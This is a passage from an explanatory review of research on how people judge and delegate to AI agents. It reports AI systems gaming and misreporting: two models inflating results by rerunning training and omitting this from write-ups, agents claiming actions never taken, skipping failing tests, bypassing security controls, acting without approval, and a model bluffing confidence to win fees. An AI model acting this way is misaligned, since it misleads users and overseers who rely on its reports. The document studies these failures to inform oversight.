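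Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method does nothing. If scores typically vary by about 2 points around their average, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above it. The logs show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly and for only some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

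The write-ups also described the new techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader could have confirmed every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes delegating it less worthwhile.

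### How people read an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read its explanations. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now obsolete. The models answered questions and didn't act as agents, but the participants were in a similar position to a user reading an agent's report. They usually didn't know enough to tell whether an answer was right, so they had to judge by the text.

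For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer relative to the other options. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". Users don't normally see these figures. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

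In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. Steyvers and colleagues found a calibration gap, meaning people's estimates of whether the model was right had a larger expected calibration error than the model's confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning people's estimates were worse than the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC.

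| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from their explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than the others.

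Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them evenly across all levels of model confidence, which probably made the models less accurate than people would normally find them. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. This doesn't explain the discrimination gap, though, because someone who overestimates a model's overall accuracy can still notice which answers are doubtful.

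In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 other people the model's answers, varying how certain the wording was (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and whether the explanation was long, short or absent. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although the answer was the same in each case and the longer text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

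The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence. They reused the responses from the second experiment instead of running a new one, and kept only those where wording and confidence happened to match, for example where the model had written "I am not sure" and its measured confidence was low. Both gaps were smaller for all three models in this selection, so people can evidently use a model's expression of doubt when it is accurate.

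But in the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also chose an answer themselves, matched wording improved their judgments without making their answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the AI. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. A programmer may be better placed, because if she knows which fix is doubtful, she can test it or do the job by hand.

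Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models write with more confidence than they have. Developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already given an answer may also produce text that supports that answer, whether or not it is right. Both reasons could also apply to an agent's summary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users accepted more wrong answers after reading certain kinds of explanations, which suggests that persuasive explanations are still a problem.

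### The failures that users don't count

A user who works with an agent every day can judge it by more than its explanations, but only if she notices its failures. Mittal and colleagues studied "delegation failures," in which an agent handles a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, and sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

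| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It takes a drastic step without asking |
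| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals a customer's details |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It makes failing tests pass by skipping them |

These figures show that inaccurate reports are a familiar complaint. An agent told one user that it had updated all 15 files, and the user learned only later that it had left one unchanged. The figures don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or surprises them, and the researchers left out cases where the agent wasn't able to do the task.

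The researchers then surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate to agents. Each read short scenarios about five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. People tended to rate the more serious categories as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. The failures they considered both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without permission.

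The participants gave opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would have noticed the failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. The direction of the link is also uncertain, since expecting to miss a failure may lead people to consider it more serious. But the pattern is plausible for agents, because users can see an annoying tone on the screen but may not see that a security check was disabled.

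If this holds in practice, a user's running impression will be further off about how much harm failures do than about how many there are. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, and each success saves her 40 minutes. Twenty tasks end in minor failures that lose her 20 minutes each, and she notices 16 of them. Four end in serious failures that lose her 1,000 minutes each, and she notices one. The other three cause trouble later that she doesn't trace to the agent.

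| | What happens | What she notices |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 20 | 16 |
| Serious failures | 4 | 1 |
| Success rate | 76% | 83% |
| Time lost to failures | 4,400 minutes | 1,320 minutes |
| Average result per task | loss of 14 minutes | gain of 20 minutes |

Her estimate of the agent's reliability is only seven points too high, but she is wrong about whether to delegate at all.

Users' impressions of an agent are even less reliable because they don't readily recall its failures. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the study's 23 categories of failure. When participants later read the scenarios, each category was recognised by some of them from their own experience. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery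 or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often participants recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how often they recognised it.

People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with such failures. But people who had experienced a failure without noticing it would have answered that they hadn't had one. The survey also recruited current users, so it was unlikely to include anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. These selection effects could make failures look milder and more visible than they are.

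### When the agent gains from being trusted

Most of the overstatement described so far could be an honest mistake or a side effect of training. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask what happens if an agent benefits whenever someone delegates to it, as a seller that charges for each of its agent's tasks might. The user in their study is a mathematical rule that updates its beliefs perfectly after each result, and a language model plays the agent in the experiments, so no people took part.

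In the game, a finished task is worth r to the user. She can do it herself with certain success, which costs her effort e, or pay the agent a smaller fee c and risk failure. Delegating pays when the probability of success is above

1 − (e − c) / r

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to the user, she values the effort of doing it herself at 40, and the agent's fee is 10. She then does better by delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.70. The agent can tell whether the task is easy or hard for it, and it reports high or low confidence. It receives the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether its reports are honest or aimed only at earning the fee, and she learns how well it would have done only if she delegates.

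Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reporting by a self-interested agent is not a stable outcome in a two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

How often it bluffs depends on how much it values its reputation. Suppose one failure after a bluff would cost it the next fee, and it succeeds at hard tasks with probability q. If the current fee has weight δ in its calculations and the next one has weight 1 − δ, it will bluff on every hard task when

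δ > (1 − δ) × (1 − q)

The left side is what the agent gains now, and the right side is what it expects to lose later. If q is 0.15, the agent always bluffs when the current fee has more than about 46% of the weight, and sometimes bluffs when it has less. If its reputation can survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. In unusual cases an agent claims low confidence in an easy task, but only if the user believes that most agents are dishonest.

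To see whether a language model would behave this way, the researchers put one in the agent's role and told it its true probability of success on each task, so any false report was a response to the incentives, not a misjudgment of its own ability. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail and 98% of those it was likely to complete. It bluffed less than the theory predicts for a perfectly self-interested agent, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would trust it.

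If half of all tasks are hard, these rates mean that 64% of the tasks on which the model reports high confidence are easy, compared with only 4% of those on which it reports low confidence. As with the coding agents, an admission of doubt is far more trustworthy than a claim of success.

The incentives had a similar effect on real mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. Outside the game, its average confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the game reduced this difference to 13.9 points.

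The experiment shows what a model does when its payoff in a game depends on being chosen, but it doesn't show that agents on the market aim to be chosen. Arghal and colleagues argue that agents could acquire this aim without anyone deliberately designing it, because training on human feedback can encourage models to flatter or deceive.

They also calculated that, with the measured amount of bluffing, a user who takes every report at face value loses 68% of the benefit an honest agent would have brought her, averaged over the situations they tested. Even if she knows exactly how often the agent bluffs, 71% of that loss remains, because she still can't tell which confident reports are bluffs. If honest reports would have saved her 100 minutes, she loses 68 of them to bluffing, and knowing how often the agent bluffs would win back only about 20.

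## Whether people delegate on their beliefs, on performance or for other reasons

The argument that unreliable agents will get little autonomy assumes that people delegate according to how reliable they believe an agent is. If they do, making their beliefs more accurate also improves their delegation. But someone who is short of time or can't do a job herself may hand it to an agent she knows is unreliable.

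### Belief and self-confidence

Biswas and colleagues tested how beliefs affect delegation in an experiment with 240 US adults. Each participant was given ten questions in each of three tasks, which produced 7,200 decisions. The tasks were judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose between answering it themselves and letting an AI answer, and they could earn a performance bonus of up to £3. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were right on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

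After every question, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even when they had answered the question themselves. They then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right and rated their confidence in their own ability.

Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in themselves. The researchers estimate that a participant with a 50% chance of delegating would have a 64% chance if her belief in the AI's accuracy were 30 percentage points higher, and a 39% chance if her confidence in herself were 30 points higher instead.

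People reasonably consider their confidence in their own ability when deciding whether to delegate, because the right choice depends partly on how well they could do the task themselves. But they can misjudge that ability, and if they overrate it, they will delegate too little even when they know exactly how good the AI is.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on AI mainly because of their subjective beliefs rather than its objective performance. The evidence that beliefs matter is strong, but the experiment can't rule out that performance also matters separately. Participants delegated more in the tasks where the AI was better, even at the same stated belief. For example, someone with a 50% chance of delegating a grammar question would have about a 76% chance of delegating a picture question if she thought the AI was equally accurate at both.

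Participants may have responded to the AI's successes in a way that their stated estimates didn't capture. They may also have found grammar questions easier to answer themselves, or travel planning more tedious. Each level of accuracy was used in only one task, so the design can't separate these explanations.

### Learning at half speed

The experiment also measured how quickly people learn from what they see. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise an estimate in the light of new evidence, and for a success rate it takes a simple form. One can describe a user's starting belief as if she had already seen a certain number of successes, a, and failures, b. Statisticians write this as Beta(a, b). After she has seen some real results, her estimate should be

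(a + successes) / (a + b + tasks)

The larger a + b is, the more evidence it takes to change her mind.

Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked participants what they would think of the AI if its next answer turned out to be right, and what they would think if it turned out to be wrong. From these answers, the researchers calculated how far each result should have moved each participant's estimate of the AI. The estimates moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the participants' own predictions implied.

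Careless answers to the hypothetical questions could make this figure too low. The estimate was slightly lower, at 0.47, when the researchers applied looser quality checks to those answers. But careless answers would have to be very common to explain the whole difference.

Suppose a user starts with a belief of Beta(8, 2) about an agent's success rate, so she expects it to succeed 80% of the time. She gives it ten tasks, and it succeeds at five. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should now be (8 + 5) / (10 + 10), or 0.65. If she adjusts her estimate only half as far, it will be 0.725. If delegating is worthwhile only above a success rate of 0.70, she would stop delegating after the full update but continue after the half update.

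| | Bayesian | Half-speed learner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After five successes and five failures | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.70 | stops delegating | keeps delegating |

If the agent keeps failing half the time, the Bayesian's estimate falls below 0.70 after about five tasks, and the slower learner's estimate does so after about 20. Delegating breaks even at a success rate of 0.70 if, for example, a success saves 30 minutes and a failure loses 70. Delegating to an agent that succeeds half the time then loses 20 minutes per task on average, so the slower learner loses about five hours over the 15 extra tasks. We can't tell from the experiment whether people keep learning this slowly, because each task ended after ten questions.

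Slow learning can also cause under-delegation. A user who starts with a poor opinion of an agent will take longer than she should to notice that it has improved. This differs from algorithm aversion, where people abandon a good system after seeing it make mistakes.

Participants' beliefs also carried over between largely unrelated tasks. Participants who finished one task with estimates 10 points higher than others' started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Some people may simply have a high opinion of AI at everything, so this doesn't prove that experience in one task changed expectations in the next. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of inclination to trust automation gave starting estimates about 8 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over almost disappeared, but this comparison is weak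 because it has only two observations per person.

Another of their results is more convincing because the tasks came in random order, so chance determined whether a participant had just seen the AI do well or badly. Participants who had just done the picture task, where the AI was right 90% of the time, expected it to do about 5 points better in the next task than those who had just done the grammar task, where it was right 30% of the time. Some of the carry-over therefore seems real, but it is small compared with the 60-point difference in the accuracy they had seen.

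Participants in this experiment made a single decision each time, to accept or refuse the AI's answer. A user whose agent works for an hour can interrupt it, redirect it or repair the result, so she doesn't have to decide everything at the start. She also seldom learns the correct answer straight away, and if she does a task herself, she usually doesn't find out how the agent would have done. Her beliefs may therefore improve even more slowly than the participants' did.

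### When over-delegation pays for the worker

The model of Huang and colleagues shows when a worker who judges the AI correctly will still over-delegate because her employer bears much of the loss. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it and check. If she finds an error when checking, she redoes the task herself. The chance of success when she delegates and checks is

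p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

Here p_a is the AI's chance of success, p_w is the worker's own, and φ is the share of the AI's errors that she detects. The first term covers tasks the AI gets right, and the second covers errors she detects and corrects.

The worker chooses whichever option is best for her after subtracting the effort of working, checking and redoing. Her employer gains more from a success and loses more from a failure than she does, but bears only part of her effort. In the researchers' standard example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 to her and 14 to her employer, a failure loses her 6 and her employer 12, and the employer bears 30% of her effort. The table shows what each option is worth on average, assuming also that doing the task by hand takes her 2 units of effort and checking takes 0.7.

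| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worth to her | Worth to her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, finding 20% of errors | 70% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Delegates and checks, finding 60% of errors | 81% | 4.2 | 8.7 |

A worker who would find only 20% of the AI's errors does best to delegate without checking. She knows that the AI is worse at the task than she is, but she values the effort she saves more than she minds the extra failures. Her employer would much prefer her to do the work by hand. For a worker who finds 60% of the errors, delegating and checking is best for both her and the employer. The same AI therefore improves one worker's results and harms the other's because they differ in how well they check.

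False beliefs change what she does in a predictable way. If she can't check well, she delegates when the effort of working by hand is greater than

14 × (0.75 − believed p_a)

Success is worth 14 units more to her than failure. If she correctly believes that the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she delegates any task that would take her more than 1.4 units of effort. If she believes it succeeds 70% of the time, she delegates any task that would take more than 0.7, including some she would be better off doing herself. If she believes it succeeds 60% of the time, she delegates only tasks that would take more than 2.1. The worker in the table would then do the task by hand, and her employer would gain 2 units from her mistake.

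Huang and colleagues find the same pattern across workers of different abilities. Overestimating the AI widens the range of workers whose results get worse. Underestimating it reduces both the number of workers who get worse results and the number who get better ones.

A better AI can have the same effect as an overestimate of its reliability. For example, a worker who finds few errors, and for whom the task takes only 1 unit of effort, does it by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time, because that is worth 3.5 to her and delegating is worth 3.1. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes worth 3.8 to her and she switches. Her employer's result then falls from 7.2 to 6.2, even though she judges the AI's reliability correctly. A shortage of time can also lead people to delegate. Huang and colleagues show that when a worker has too little time to do the task by hand, and checks too poorly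 for checking to be worthwhile, she delegates without checking, even though she would otherwise have avoided the AI.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often real workers are in this position. Better information about the AI's reliability would not reduce over-delegation by workers who are, because they already judge that reliability correctly.

### Actions that nobody can undo

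People may also hold back from delegating to an agent that does good work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used chatbots, but few had much experience with agents. After each task, they rated the agent on five-point scales.

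| Task | Success of the result | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

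In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have let him read the text first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without her approval.

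Students were nearly as relaxed about the assignment task as about finding a deadline. The researchers had expected the assignment task to have the highest stakes, since a student who hands in the wrong file may lose marks. Students were probably relaxed because the agent only named a file, which they could still check before submitting. By contrast, an email reaches somebody else at once, and the sender can't take it back. So high stakes alone don't seem to make people want control.

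The students' reaction may have less to do with authority than the term "delegation regret" suggests. A person can be pleased with an email and still think it was risky to send it unread. Suppose a student needs one minute to read a draft, and one email in 20 contains a mistake that would take an hour to fix. If she always notices the mistake, reading takes one minute per email and saves her three on average. Her wish to see the draft then follows from the agent's reliability and the consequences of failure, which is consistent with the basic rule for delegating.

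Other reactions are harder to explain this way. In the schedule task, the agent saved its plan as a file without saying so, and 8 of the 20 students wrote that this had surprised them. An extra file does almost no harm, so these students seem either to have valued knowing what the agent was doing for its own sake or to have taken the unannounced file as a sign that it might do something worse.

The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result. All students did the tasks in the same order, and they used a single agent that doesn't show drafts before sending. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students minded most that the email couldn't be undone, that another person would see it, or something else. The study recorded what students wanted, not what they would do with an agent of their own. After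 the tasks, 18 of the 20 considered OpenClaw riskier than a normal chatbot, but none of them refused to use it in future.

### Work that people want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about a much wider range of tasks. They wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person rated one scenario from each area. For the main question, people supposed that an AI could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Since the question assumed that the AI was capable, people who gave low ratings should have had some other reason for keeping the work.

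People wanted to delegate most in travel (average 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least in mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". Across all scenarios, people chose to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and nothing in 16%.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each of several attitudes related to these answers, holding the other attitudes constant. For each attitude, the table shows the difference between people who gave the lowest possible answer and people who gave the highest.

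| Attitude or experience | Difference in desired delegation (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI to complete the task | 1.9 higher |
| Wish for the AI to lead when working with a person | 0.8 higher |
| Expecting to save money | 0.3 higher |
| Having used AI for the task before | 0.2 higher |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | 0.3 lower |
| Concern about privacy | no clear difference |

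Trust mattered most, even though the question told people to assume that the AI could do the task. They may not have believed the assumption, or they may have thought an AI could be capable of a task and still do it badly. Either way, the result supports the premise that delegation depends on beliefs about the agent. Wanting the AI to lead adds little to the explanation, because it is almost the same as wanting to delegate.

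The worry about fulfilment can lead people to keep a task regardless of how well an agent would perform it. Somebody who enjoys writing stories or planning a workout gains little from an agent that does it perfectly. This worry has a small effect compared with trust, but the effect may be larger for the few tasks a person cares about most. The survey covered many tasks that hardly anybody does for pleasure, such as tracking lost baggage.

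People were most concerned about privacy in mental health and personal finance. But when trust and the other attitudes were held equal, people who were more concerned about privacy wanted to delegate just as much as those who were less concerned. Privacy concerns may still reduce delegation by lowering trust, since someone who expects a company to misuse her data has reason to trust its agent less. The analysis would then count this as an effect of trust.

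Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do the task, and concluded that many want it to do much of the work while a person makes the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent to find a suitable appointment but ask before confirming it. However, only 8.8% of answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or control, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention approval may still have wanted it. All 20 of the students mentioned approval after an agent had sent an email in their name. Perhaps people don't think about such limits until an agent crosses one. If so, surveys about imaginary agents will underestimate how much control people want.

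### Low trust and heavy use

People's stated trust in an AI is only moderately linked to how much they use it, which suggests that delegation doesn't depend on beliefs about reliability alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in what they did. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision before and after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted how far they followed it, and the effect was modest. Between 38% and 44% of people changed from approval to rejection after the conversation, whichever version of the AI they had talked to.

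A perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not be desirable. As Raees and Papangelis point out, trust is a broad impression, while people decide whether to rely on an AI case by case. Someone who trusts a good system but rejects its occasional bad advice will follow it less often than someone who accepts all of its advice. Trust and reliance may therefore differ partly because people judge individual answers well.

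Other mismatches are unrelated to the quality of the answers. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they didn't trust AI much, because it makes things up, reasons superficially and is weak at mathematics. They trusted human experts more, but avoided them for fear of embarrassment or looking incompetent, and relied heavily on AI instead. Convincing these students that AI is even less reliable than they think might not reduce their use of it much, since they don't use it for its reliability.

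People's statements about their own delegation can be wrong too. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes using a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, from data that didn't record who had left. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI, on a five-level scale from letting the agent decide everything to deciding everything themselves. The researchers then used the same scale to rate what each participant did.

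The 12 people with less data science experience were on average about one level less involved than they had said. Seven of them had overstated their involvement and none had understated it. The eight experts were about right on average, though five were more involved than they had said and three were less involved. One designer had described his way of working as human-led, but he sent the agent only two prompts. The first contained the whole task, and the second asked whether the result met the requirements. Only 4 of the 20 people changed their rating after the session.

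Participants had rated their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar and rushed, so some of the difference may come from the situation. But people often use agents under a deadline, for work they haven't done before. The study had only 20 participants, and Ma and colleagues present their results as ideas for larger studies to test.

Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident in the result at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no more complete or valid. Those who left more to the agent got more of the task done but understood less of it. Of the 15 who produced a working model, 11 had one with a basic flaw that they didn't notice. The agent had invented a stand-in for the missing record of who left, then predicted that stand-in from the same data used to create it, so the model looked highly accurate but predicted nothing useful.

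The participant with the least trust in AI delegated the work anyway. She was a designer who lacked the skills for the task, and she said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." Afterward, she gave the lowest possible rating to both her success and her confidence in the result. A false belief about the agent can't explain her choice, because she expected little of it.

The model of Huang and colleagues shows why such a choice can make sense. Suppose she would succeed at the task only 10% of the time by herself, and that she assigns success and failure the same values as in the earlier example. Working by hand is worth −4.6 to her, before counting the effort. Delegating to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time is worth −3.2. Unless she can turn the job down or pass it to a colleague, the agent is her best option even though it usually fails, and she would also struggle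 to check its work.

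## How much users let coding agents do, and how well they check them

The designer who used a coding agent despite distrusting it was one of 20 people in a half-hour study, whereas a company that sells an agent can follow far more users for months. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic analysed records of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience with it. The records show what users did but not why, so it is hard to tell whether they had good reason to stop checking.

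### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic also counted how often users interrupted the agent during a turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

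Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Part of the rise in auto-approve could be a selection effect, because few users get as far as 750 sessions. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its study five months later had averaged about five a day. Suppose one newcomer in five is a heavy user who auto-approves 40% of sessions, and the others auto-approve 15%. The average for newcomers is then

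0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%

Once only the heavy users remain, the average is 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Some people may also have taken a while to change the default setting.

The interruption rates are also ambiguous evidence of how closely users check agents. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a newcomer's, interrupting 9% of turns rather than 5% means slightly fewer interruptions per action. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Users evidently check whether the work is on track, but this is weaker evidence that they watch for harm.

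People who know more about a task also get more work out of each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate users' expertise at their task in about 400,000 sessions. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. Among similar tasks and users, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. Most of the raw difference therefore seems to come from other differences between the groups, such as the kinds of work experts do.

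Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic could verify success, for instance from passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. This fits the idea that people delegate more where delegation works. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert when the agent does what she wants.

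### What the longest runs show

To see how much the most ambitious users let coding agents do, Anthropic tracked the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. That percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

The long turns lengthened smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. If model capability alone determined how long people let the agent work, turn length should jump with each release and stay flat in between. Anthropic therefore suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent more and setting more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving.

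This argument works only if users respond to a new model at once. If they take weeks to discover what it can do, a sudden gain in capability would also produce a gradual rise. Such a delay wouldn't be surprising, since people in the experiment revised their estimates of an AI only about half as far as they should have. The curve also became less smooth, falling from mid-January while the number of users doubled. The AI newsletter Latent Space notes that it recovered when Claude Opus 4.6 was released. Trust therefore probably contributed to the growth, but the curve can't show how much.

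Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar message. All three companies earn money when people delegate more to AI, so a plausible argument isn't enough to support the claim.

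The argument rests partly on comparing the longest turns in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is how long a person would need, while Anthropic's is how long the agent ran, and that difference is large enough to invalidate the argument. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers seven hours of human work, which is more than METR's five.

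A 50% success rate is also a low standard for saying that a model can "handle" a task. At the threshold of 0.67 from the earlier example, a user is right not to delegate five-hour tasks to an agent that fails half of them.

Anthropic also has evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They evidently could intervene less without getting worse results. But the models improved over the same months, so the staff may have been giving the agent about the right amount of freedom all along.

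*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The table compares its results for Claude Code with Anthropic's, as a partial independent check.

| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | about 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
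| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent writes |
| How often the agent stops to ask for clarification | more often than users interrupt it | about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt it |

In both sources, most turns are short and a few are very long. The sources differ on whether the agent or the user is more likely to stop the work. Baumann and colleagues also found that interruptions stayed stable over time, but they measured this by date, not by each user's experience. The developers they studied were early adopters willing to work in public, and neither source represents coding-agent users in general.

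Users in the SWE-chat logs also delegated more over time. In February 2026, the agent wrote practically all of the committed code in under 20% of sessions, and by late summer it did so in over half. An automatic scanner found that these sessions introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves. People may delegate this much on different kinds of project, so the gap doesn't prove that delegation caused the flaws. But it doesn't support the view that users could safely delegate much more.

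Anthropic's measurements of what users do therefore hold up fairly well, but its conclusion that they grant too little autonomy doesn't follow from them.

### Approving nearly everything

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

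A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve requests without checking them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous request and allows the rest approves 99.9% of all requests, and a user who never looks approves 100%. To tell these users apart, somebody has to show them a dangerous request and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command in a coding agent's permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, in an environment built for the test, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the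 dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

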